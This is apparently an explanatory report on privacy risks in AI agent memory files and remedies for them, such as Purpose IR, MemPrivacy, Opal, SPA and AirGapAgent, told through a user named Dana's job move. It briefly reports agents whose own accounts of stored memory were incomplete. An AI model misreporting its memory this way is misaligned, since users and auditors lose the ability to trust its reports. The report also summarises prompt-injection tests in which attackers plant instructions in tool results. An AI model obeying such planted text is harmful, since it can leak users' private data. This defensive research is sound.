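Data protection law may also affect which features people get. OpenAI kept Codex memories out of the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland at launch, but gave no reason in its manual. At least some users there can now have them, because Computer History, which depends on them, has been open to Business users in all three places since August 2026.

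### When a court orders a company to keep data

A lawsuit can stop a deletion that a user has already requested. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge in the case, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user asked for the deletion or privacy law required it. The publishers suing OpenAI wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work.

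OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. Under the order it had to keep them for consumer accounts and for many developers who used its models, but not for its Enterprise and Edu customers. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. That November Wang ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The users weren't parties to the case, and most of their chats had nothing to do with newspapers.

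The order concerned logs, so it didn't automatically cover every note in a separate memory store. But the same reasoning would apply to those notes, because American courts can require a party to keep and produce any relevant electronic information it controls, whoever or whatever created it. If a lawsuit depended on what an agent had stored, a judge could order its provider or deployer to preserve the memory files.

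Dana could have the same duty to keep relevant files once she reasonably expects her employer to sue over the non-compete clause, and Claude Code's automatic cleanup might then delete files she has to keep. The employer might use the line "Dana worried about being sued" to argue that she already expected a lawsuit when the agent wrote it. The GDPR also lets a controller refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim, but an order from an American court doesn't by itself override European law.

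Two American courts ruled in February 2026 on whether people must hand over material they made with AI. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud defendant had used Claude to prepare documents about his defence and later sent them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither lawyer-client privilege nor the protection for trial preparation applied, because Claude isn't a lawyer, Anthropic's terms didn't promise confidentiality, and the lawyers hadn't asked him to prepare the documents. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a woman representing herself didn't have to hand over her ChatGPT material, which he treated as her own preparation for trial.

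In both cases, people had asked an AI for help with a legal dispute. Neither ruling covered what happens to notes that an agent made unprompted, or how far a court should trust them. That trust would matter if Dana's employer relied on the plan's line about her bonus.

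## Ways to keep less user data in agent files, and how well they work

The GDPR requires the developer of Dana's career-planning app to keep only the data the app needs for its purpose, but it doesn't explain how to build an agent that does this. A developer can limit the data before the agent writes a note, as it writes, while the file is in storage, or when the agent reads the note and sends something out. Acting early helps because a line the agent never writes can't leak or turn up in a lawsuit. But early mistakes are also the hardest to undo, because the agent may have no way to recover a fact it never saved.

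*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 180 sources on these remedies and related risks. The direct evidence on long-term memory came from controlled workflows, and a developer who combines remedies doesn't automatically get the guarantees of each. Applying a result to Dana's plan file therefore usually takes some inference. Purpose IR is a partial exception, because its tests included plans that agents write.

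### Before writing: Purpose IR

Most memory systems use a fixed rule to extract the facts they save, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). The survey found less research on choosing what to save than on any other stage. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the list of permitted facts from the user's request. "IR" stands for intermediate representation, a form between the user's words and the steps a program carries out.

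Their example is a user who asks, "Do I have a meeting reminder?" To answer, the agent opens a notification with the sender's name, the time, the office, a phone number and the full message. Any of these can help it decide whether the notification is a reminder, so a filter that removes only irrelevant details would leave them all in place. But the user asked only for a yes or no, so an agent that copies these details into a plan or summary keeps more than the request called for. The researchers use the term "purpose-to-state semantic gap" for cases like this, where an agent can have good reason to inspect details that it doesn't need to keep.

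#### From a request to a graph

Purpose IR closes the gap in four steps:

1. A small language model reads the user's request and proposes what the result should contain. It doesn't see the notification, so nothing in the notification can widen the list.
2. An ordinary program, the compiler, turns the proposal into a graph and checks it. It rejects targets such as "text" or "message body", which would let everything through.
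3. An adapter, written separately for each agent framework, finds the requested values in the material the agent has read.
4. The system works out the result and builds a fresh file from the approved outputs alone. If a value is missing or ambiguous, it leaves the value out.

The graph is *P* = (*V*, *E*, *S*), where *V* is the set of steps, *E* the permitted connections between them and *S* the approved outputs, called sinks. Each step has a declared output type, such as a date or a yes/no answer. Only the first steps, called leaves, can use the raw material. Later steps receive the leaves' results.

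Dana's request to plan her whole move is too open-ended for this, because it doesn't name the results she wants. Part of it could be a narrower request: "Write down how long my non-compete lasts and which day in February I need to keep free for my appointment." The graph might then look like this:

```
R1  GET_VALUE  non_compete_length   (found in the contract)
R2  GET_VALUE  appointment_date     (found in the calendar)
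R3  COMPOSE    R1, R2               (a note with two fields)
Sink: R3
```

The agent still reads the contract and the calendar entry, but the file contains only "Non-compete: 12 months" and "Keep 11 Feb clear". Neither the word "cardiology" nor the agent's guess about a follow-up appointment can get into the file.

The line "manager does not know yet" would disappear too, which is a drawback because it helps the agent protect her secret. To keep the line, she would have to add something like "and note who you mustn't contact" to her request. Her new employer and start date would stay in any plan for the move, since the plan is about them.

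#### Two guarantees and what they assume

The first guarantee, release confinement, is that every fact in the saved file comes from an approved output and traces back only to data that the steps leading to that output were allowed to use. For example, a phone number can't end up in the file just because it was next to the meeting time.

The second is purpose noninterference. Let *O*₁ and *O*₂ be two versions of the material the agent reads, and let *C*ℓ(*O*) be the result of leaf ℓ. Then

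if *C*ℓ(*O*₁) = *C*ℓ(*O*₂) for every leaf ℓ that feeds a sink, then *F*(*O*₁) = *F*(*O*₂),

where *F* is the set of facts in the saved file. If Dana's calendar had "Dentist" on 11 February instead of "Cardiology", the leaf would return the same date and the file would contain the same facts. Nobody could tell from the file which kind of appointment she has. This is a stronger protection than deleting a word, because it also rules out paraphrases and hints.

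Both proofs assume that the adapter finds the right values, that every step matches its declared type and that the final file is built only from the sinks. The second also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Neither proof shows that the graph matches what the user meant. Both proofs cover only the reusable state that the system rebuilds, so a separate conversation log could still contain Dana's full calendar entry.

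#### Results on 1,200 cases

The researchers tested Purpose IR on 1,200 cases, 400 in each of three agent frameworks. A case passed the privacy check if the saved material contained nothing unauthorised, and the task check if it contained everything the user had asked for.

| Method | Passed on privacy | Passed on the task | Passed on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 80.5% | 23.9% |
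| Presidio, Microsoft's tool for masking personal data | 26.0% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| A small model told to filter by the request | 96.2% | 26.5% | 25.3% |
| Fides, an information-flow control system | 99.1% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Presidio barely improved on no protection. The small model removed nearly everything private but also most of what the user wanted. Purpose IR scored 27.5 percentage points higher on the combined measure than Fides, the strongest of the other high-privacy methods.

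Building the file from approved outputs provides most of the privacy protection. Switching that step off lowered the privacy score to 34.9% and increased the average saved file size from 203 bytes to 679.

The graph did not improve these scores, because none of the 1,200 cases required the system to combine several values. A flat list of permitted fields did equally well. In a separate test of 300 requests that did require combining values, the small model and compiler captured the intended meaning 194 times, and a much larger model raised this to 288. On the 30 most complex requests, which are closer to Dana's plan, the small model succeeded 12 times and the larger one 22 times. All 300 results passed on privacy with either model, so a mistake would be more likely to leave out a line Dana needs than to expose a secret.

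Purpose IR can extract only the kinds of information on a registered list, such as meeting links, tracking numbers and error codes. A developer would probably have to add non-compete clauses and notice dates to the list, along with adapters that can find them. That is realistic for a career-planning app but much harder for a general assistant.

The system also did less well in tests of the agent's actions than in tests of its saved files. On 493 scenarios from PrivacyLens, an existing privacy test, 77.3% of the agent's actions were both private and helpful, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method. About 13% failed on privacy, so the 99.6% figure doesn't apply to emails.

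### At writing: redaction, refusals and sensitive topics

#### Why a filter catches a password

OpenAI publishes no success rate for Codex's redaction of secrets, and it still tells users not to store secrets in memories.

Passwords and access keys are good targets for automatic removal because a program can search for their typical patterns without understanding the note. An access key often begins with a fixed prefix followed by a long run of random characters, which rarely appears in ordinary writing. A password may look like a normal word, but it often comes after "password:" or inside a login command.

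"Leaving for a competitor in March" has no such pattern. It is six common words that would be harmless in a news story about a chief executive. The phrase is sensitive here because Dana's manager doesn't know about her plan and may be able to open the file, and a pattern filter can't detect either fact. A filter that blocked "competitor" would also delete Dana's notes on market research.

Language models can recognise more private details than fixed patterns can. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to find private details in conversations before the text leaves the user's device. It scored each model by F1, which combines the share of the model's finds that were correct with the share of the private details it found. The best of these models scored 86% on the paper's own test, compared with 78% for the best general-purpose model and 36% for OpenAI's Privacy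 Filter, which covers eight fixed categories. On a second set of conversations, with fewer private details, the gap between the MemPrivacy model and Privacy Filter was much smaller, with scores of 94% and 85%.

The first comparison favours MemPrivacy, because the researchers trained it on the same categories that the test used. Those categories include names, medical records and bank details, but leave out general preferences and habits. A secret plan to resign might count as information that could harm someone's "fair opportunity", but it isn't among the kinds of record the researchers list.

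#### Placeholders and anonymised notes

MemPrivacy replaces each private detail with a label, such as `EMAIL_1`, before sending the text to a memory system in the cloud. It stores the real values in a database on the user's device and puts them back into the reply. Because the labels show what type of information they replace, the memory systems lost at most 1.6% of their usefulness in the researchers' tests.

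For Dana, a stored note might become "Dana to start at `EMPLOYER_1` by `DATE_1`". This hides Varley's name from the company that stores the note, but still reveals that she is leaving her job. The real values would be on her laptop, so the method gives little protection against an employer with administrator rights.

*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) describes a related system, SP-Mem, which makes only cleaned notes searchable. It stores the exact values separately and restores them when the task needs them and the user has agreed. Lin and colleagues point out that its tests used invented people and simulated consent, so they don't show how carefully real users would answer consent requests.

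Another approach is to rewrite the whole note so that a reader can't infer personal attributes from it. Kaneko and colleagues tried this on the summaries in their simulation of 80 conversations. A model could then infer less about the users, and the assistant kept most of the helpfulness it had gained from memory. But the assistant lost most of its ability to follow on from earlier conversations, because the rewriting removed details it needed. Telling the assistant not to presuppose users' attributes preserved more of that ability.

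#### Refusals and the sensitive-topics setting

A model can also decline to save sensitive information. According to Anthropic, Claude "usually refuses" to put such information in memory files when a developer uses the company's memory tool. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude refuses, and it advises developers who want stronger protection to add a check that strips sensitive data before the app saves the file.

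A model's judgement is more flexible than a pattern because it can take the conversation into account, but it is also less predictable. Dash and colleagues found health details in ChatGPT's memories even though OpenAI had trained it not to save them, which is a reason not to rely on a model's judgement to keep such details out.

The Claude app and Cowork share one memory, which by default leaves out health, race, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can turn these topics on, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something about one of them. It doesn't save what they said before that. Some items stay out of memory whatever the setting, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

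With the default setting, Claude should leave Dana's cardiology appointment out of its memory. Her job move is probably the fact she most wants to hide, but it isn't on the list of things to leave out. The list resembles the GDPR's categories of sensitive data, which protect people from common kinds of discrimination but don't cover secrets that matter because one particular person might read them.

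Leaving out health information can also cause problems. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude could take into account when it suggests recipes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more serious example, a medical agent that fails to record a drug allergy. The survey recommends setting the filter according to how much harm a missing note could do, so a medical agent should save more than a casual chat assistant.

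No filter at this stage can reliably catch a secret that only emerges later. Yang and colleagues explain that when an agent saves a harmless date or code, the notes that will make it sensitive may not exist yet. When Dana's agent writes "Keep 11 Feb clear", the line reveals nothing about her health, but it could a week later if the agent saves a clinic's address with the same date.

### In storage: scope, encryption and expiry

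#### A separate store for each user and project

A separate folder for each user keeps other people's agents from reading Dana's notes. Separate project folders also keep notes about her job move out of sessions about spreadsheets, but they prevent the agent from using a helpful preference from one project in another.

Agents that serve a whole team need finer rules. In *AIM* (2026), a language model labels each memory public or private before the system stores it, and the label determines who can retrieve, change or delete the memory. The model is instructed to treat team meetings and deadlines as signs that a memory is public, and individual schedules and health as signs that it is private. Dana's note about handing in her notice by a certain date has features of both, and if the model wrongly labeled it public, everyone could see it.

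Summaries need a rule too, because an agent may combine notes meant for different people. Lin and colleagues describe a system in which the people allowed to read a summary are those allowed to read every note it draws on. If one note is for Dana and Tom and another is for Dana alone, only Dana may read a summary of both.

Separate stores limit whose agent can retrieve a note, but Dana's own agent can still reveal it, as the SPORE attack on isolated memories showed.

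#### What encryption can't do

Developers can have the memory tool encrypt the notes it saves. This protects the notes if someone steals the disk or copies a backup, as long as that person doesn't also have the key. But a language model can't work from encrypted notes, so the app has to decrypt them before each use, and the text then enters the context window and reaches the model's servers. Malware in Dana's account on her laptop might also be able to decrypt the notes with the agent's key, or read them once the agent has opened the file.

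Trusted hardware narrows this gap by providing enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where a program can process data without the machine's operator seeing it. If both the memory and the model run in enclaves, the text stays hidden from the company that provides the service, even during use.

Even with encryption and an enclave, an operator can see which encrypted records an agent fetches. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can reveal almost as much as the question itself, because the fetched records resemble the question. If the agent always opened the same three records before contacting a lawyer, the operator could start to guess what those records were about.

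Opal hides this with oblivious RAM, which reads and rewrites a fixed number of encrypted blocks for every request, regardless of which ones it needs. It keeps a compact index of people, sources and dates inside the enclave, so it can narrow the search without revealing anything to the disk outside. Opal answered questions in 2.27 seconds, about twice as fast as a secure system that loads a user's entire memory for each request. It saved a new memory in 0.48 seconds, about 14 times as fast as that system, and its infrastructure cost 19 times less. The tests used synthetic personal data, but a major AI provider is considering the technique for a service with millions of users.

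The operator can still tell whether a user is asking a question or saving a memory, and how long the requests and replies are. Opal's protection also depends on nobody breaking into the enclave, and researchers keep finding indirect ways to extract information from such hardware. Opal protects Dana only from the operator, so an agent inside a perfect enclave could still write "cardiology" in an email to Tom.

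#### Expiry dates

RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends purging stored memory when it is no longer needed. For the memory tool, Anthropic suggests that developers periodically delete files that nobody has accessed for a long time.

This is easy to build, but it deletes notes that go unread, whether or not they are outdated. Dana's agent might open the file on her job move every time she asks about work, long after she has started at Varley, and each reading would postpone the deletion. An expiry date for each fact would work better for her. The line about the bonus could expire on 30 January and the cardiology line on 12 February, while the line about the non-compete stayed until the non-compete ended.

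There is little evidence that expiry rules improve privacy. Lin and colleagues cite a simulation that compared several rules for choosing which memories to drop. The rules differed in resource use and usefulness, but the simulation found no significant difference in privacy. Expiry rules also fail to remove copies of the same information that are kept longer.

#### Files that users can inspect and edit

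Anthropic lists everything in the Claude app's memory as short files by topic, and users can read, edit or delete each one. *Always-On Agents* describes an earlier research system that turned memories into objects on the screen, which users could move and share as well as edit and delete.

Editing lets users fix problems that no filter would detect. Dana could remove "may need follow-up", which the agent made up, and replace "cardiology appointment" with "busy". She knows that her manager mustn't learn about the move, so she can judge the line about it better than any classifier. But she has to open the file first, and nobody has measured how often users of these products do.

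### At reading and release: SPA and other limits

#### How SPA tracks information

The last chance to protect a note is when the agent uses it. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) applies this method to agents that keep results from one request to the next.

For each request, SPA has the model write a complete plan as a small program before any tool runs. SPA uses the program only for that request, so it isn't a plan file like Dana's. A checker then follows every piece of data through the program and rejects the whole program if any step would break a rule. The model can't revise the program after seeing a web page, so instructions hidden in the page can't change the program's steps.

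Each value has two labels, *C* for how confidential it is and *I* for how far the system trusts its source. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ≤ *I*(*s*).

Data can move only if the destination is cleared for its level of confidentiality and the source is as trustworthy as the destination requires. A result made from several values takes the strictest confidentiality label and the lowest trust label among them, so a summary of a private calendar entry is still labelled private.

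If the developer labelled Dana's calendar as private and email to colleagues as a destination for ordinary work data, SPA would reject a program that copied "cardiology" into the message to Tom. It would also reject one that copied only the date, unless the developer had given dates a lower label.

SPA stores each result with its labels. When Dana returns on Thursday, the planning model receives a description of the stored result and its format, but not the content. The program can retrieve the content later, under the original labels.

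#### What the protection costs

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing security test, and on a version that splits each task into two to five successive requests. The attacker planted instructions in tool results and knew which tools the agent would have to use.

| Test | Flow checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
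| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Successive requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Successive requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The flow checks reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by almost half. They could prevent few additional attacks, because planning before reading any untrusted text had already stopped nearly all of these attacks. Most of the tasks the agent could no longer complete needed information from an outside source to decide an important action. Dana's search for a lawyer is one such task, because the agent has to book a free appointment listed on a law firm's website.

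Hiding stored content from the planning model reduced task completion much less. With the flow checks off, task completion was 62.5% with the content hidden and 65.9% with it shown in full. With the checks on, later requests still retrieved an earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available.

These figures measure resistance to prompt injection, not how much private data the agent kept or revealed in ordinary work. SPA may store more than a plan file would, because it saves every tool result. The descriptions can also reveal private data. A label such as "start date at Varley" reveals the new employer even when the date is hidden. The system also depends on the developer to choose the right labels. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack was a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in memory, and suggest that more precise labels could recover some of the lost tasks.

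#### Giving the agent less to read

A simpler remedy is to give the agent only part of a note. In AirGapAgent, a trusted component picks out the details a task needs before a second agent talks to outsiders. For the message to Tom, the second agent would receive only "11 February" from the plan. In tests with an early Gemini model and invented user profiles, the system protected private details in 97% of attempts to trick it. The method works only if the trusted component correctly judges what the task needs.

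Hiding too much data can keep an agent from completing its tasks. In 287 MemJoin cases with the A-Mem memory system, masking private values in the retrieved notes cut complete disclosures from 13.9% to zero, but task completion fell from 20.2% to 5.2%. Removing only the clues that linked the notes cut disclosures to 5.6% and left completion almost unchanged at 19.2%. The model also refused all or part of a request about twice as often, in 14.1% of answers. For secrets that depend on a combination of notes, removing the links looks like the better tradeoff.

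Many answers can add up to a disclosure even if each one is harmless. *DP-MemView* (2026) limits this with differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much one piece of data can influence what an outsider sees. Let *M* and *M*′ be two versions of Dana's memory that differ only in her health information. For any series of answers *t*,

Pr(*t* | *M*) ≤ *e*ᴮ × Pr(*t* | *M*′),

where *B* is a privacy budget. With *B* = 0.1, her health information could make any series of answers at most about 11% more likely. Each answer that draws on the protected information uses up some of the budget, and when it runs out the agent gets a generic version of the memory instead. The guarantee covers only what the developer has grouped under "health". If Dana's question about Varley's health cover were under "employment", it could still point to her condition.

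### What Dana would lose without the files

Keeping no files is the most thorough remedy, but it would defeat much of the agent's purpose. Without the plan, Dana would have to explain the non-compete, the bonus and the need for secrecy in every session for three months. She might forget to mention that it's secret, and each repetition would put the same facts into another conversation log.

The files also let an agent resume after an interruption without repeating finished work. For Dana, this could prevent a second email to a lawyer who has already said no.

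A readable file is also easier to check and correct than memory that only the provider can see. Dana can read what the agent has recorded, correct the length of the non-compete and confirm that a deleted line is gone from that file. An auditor can compare the file with the developer's promises. With hidden memory, both have to ask the agent what it has stored, and its answer may be incomplete, as the memory lists that Jarin and colleagues checked often were.

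If Dana's manager can open the folder, he can read the plan as easily as she can. Encryption wouldn't solve this, because an employer that administers the laptop can usually get around it or capture what appears on the screen. Purpose IR could shorten the plan, but any useful version would still have to mention the move. Dana would do better to plan the move on her own computer.
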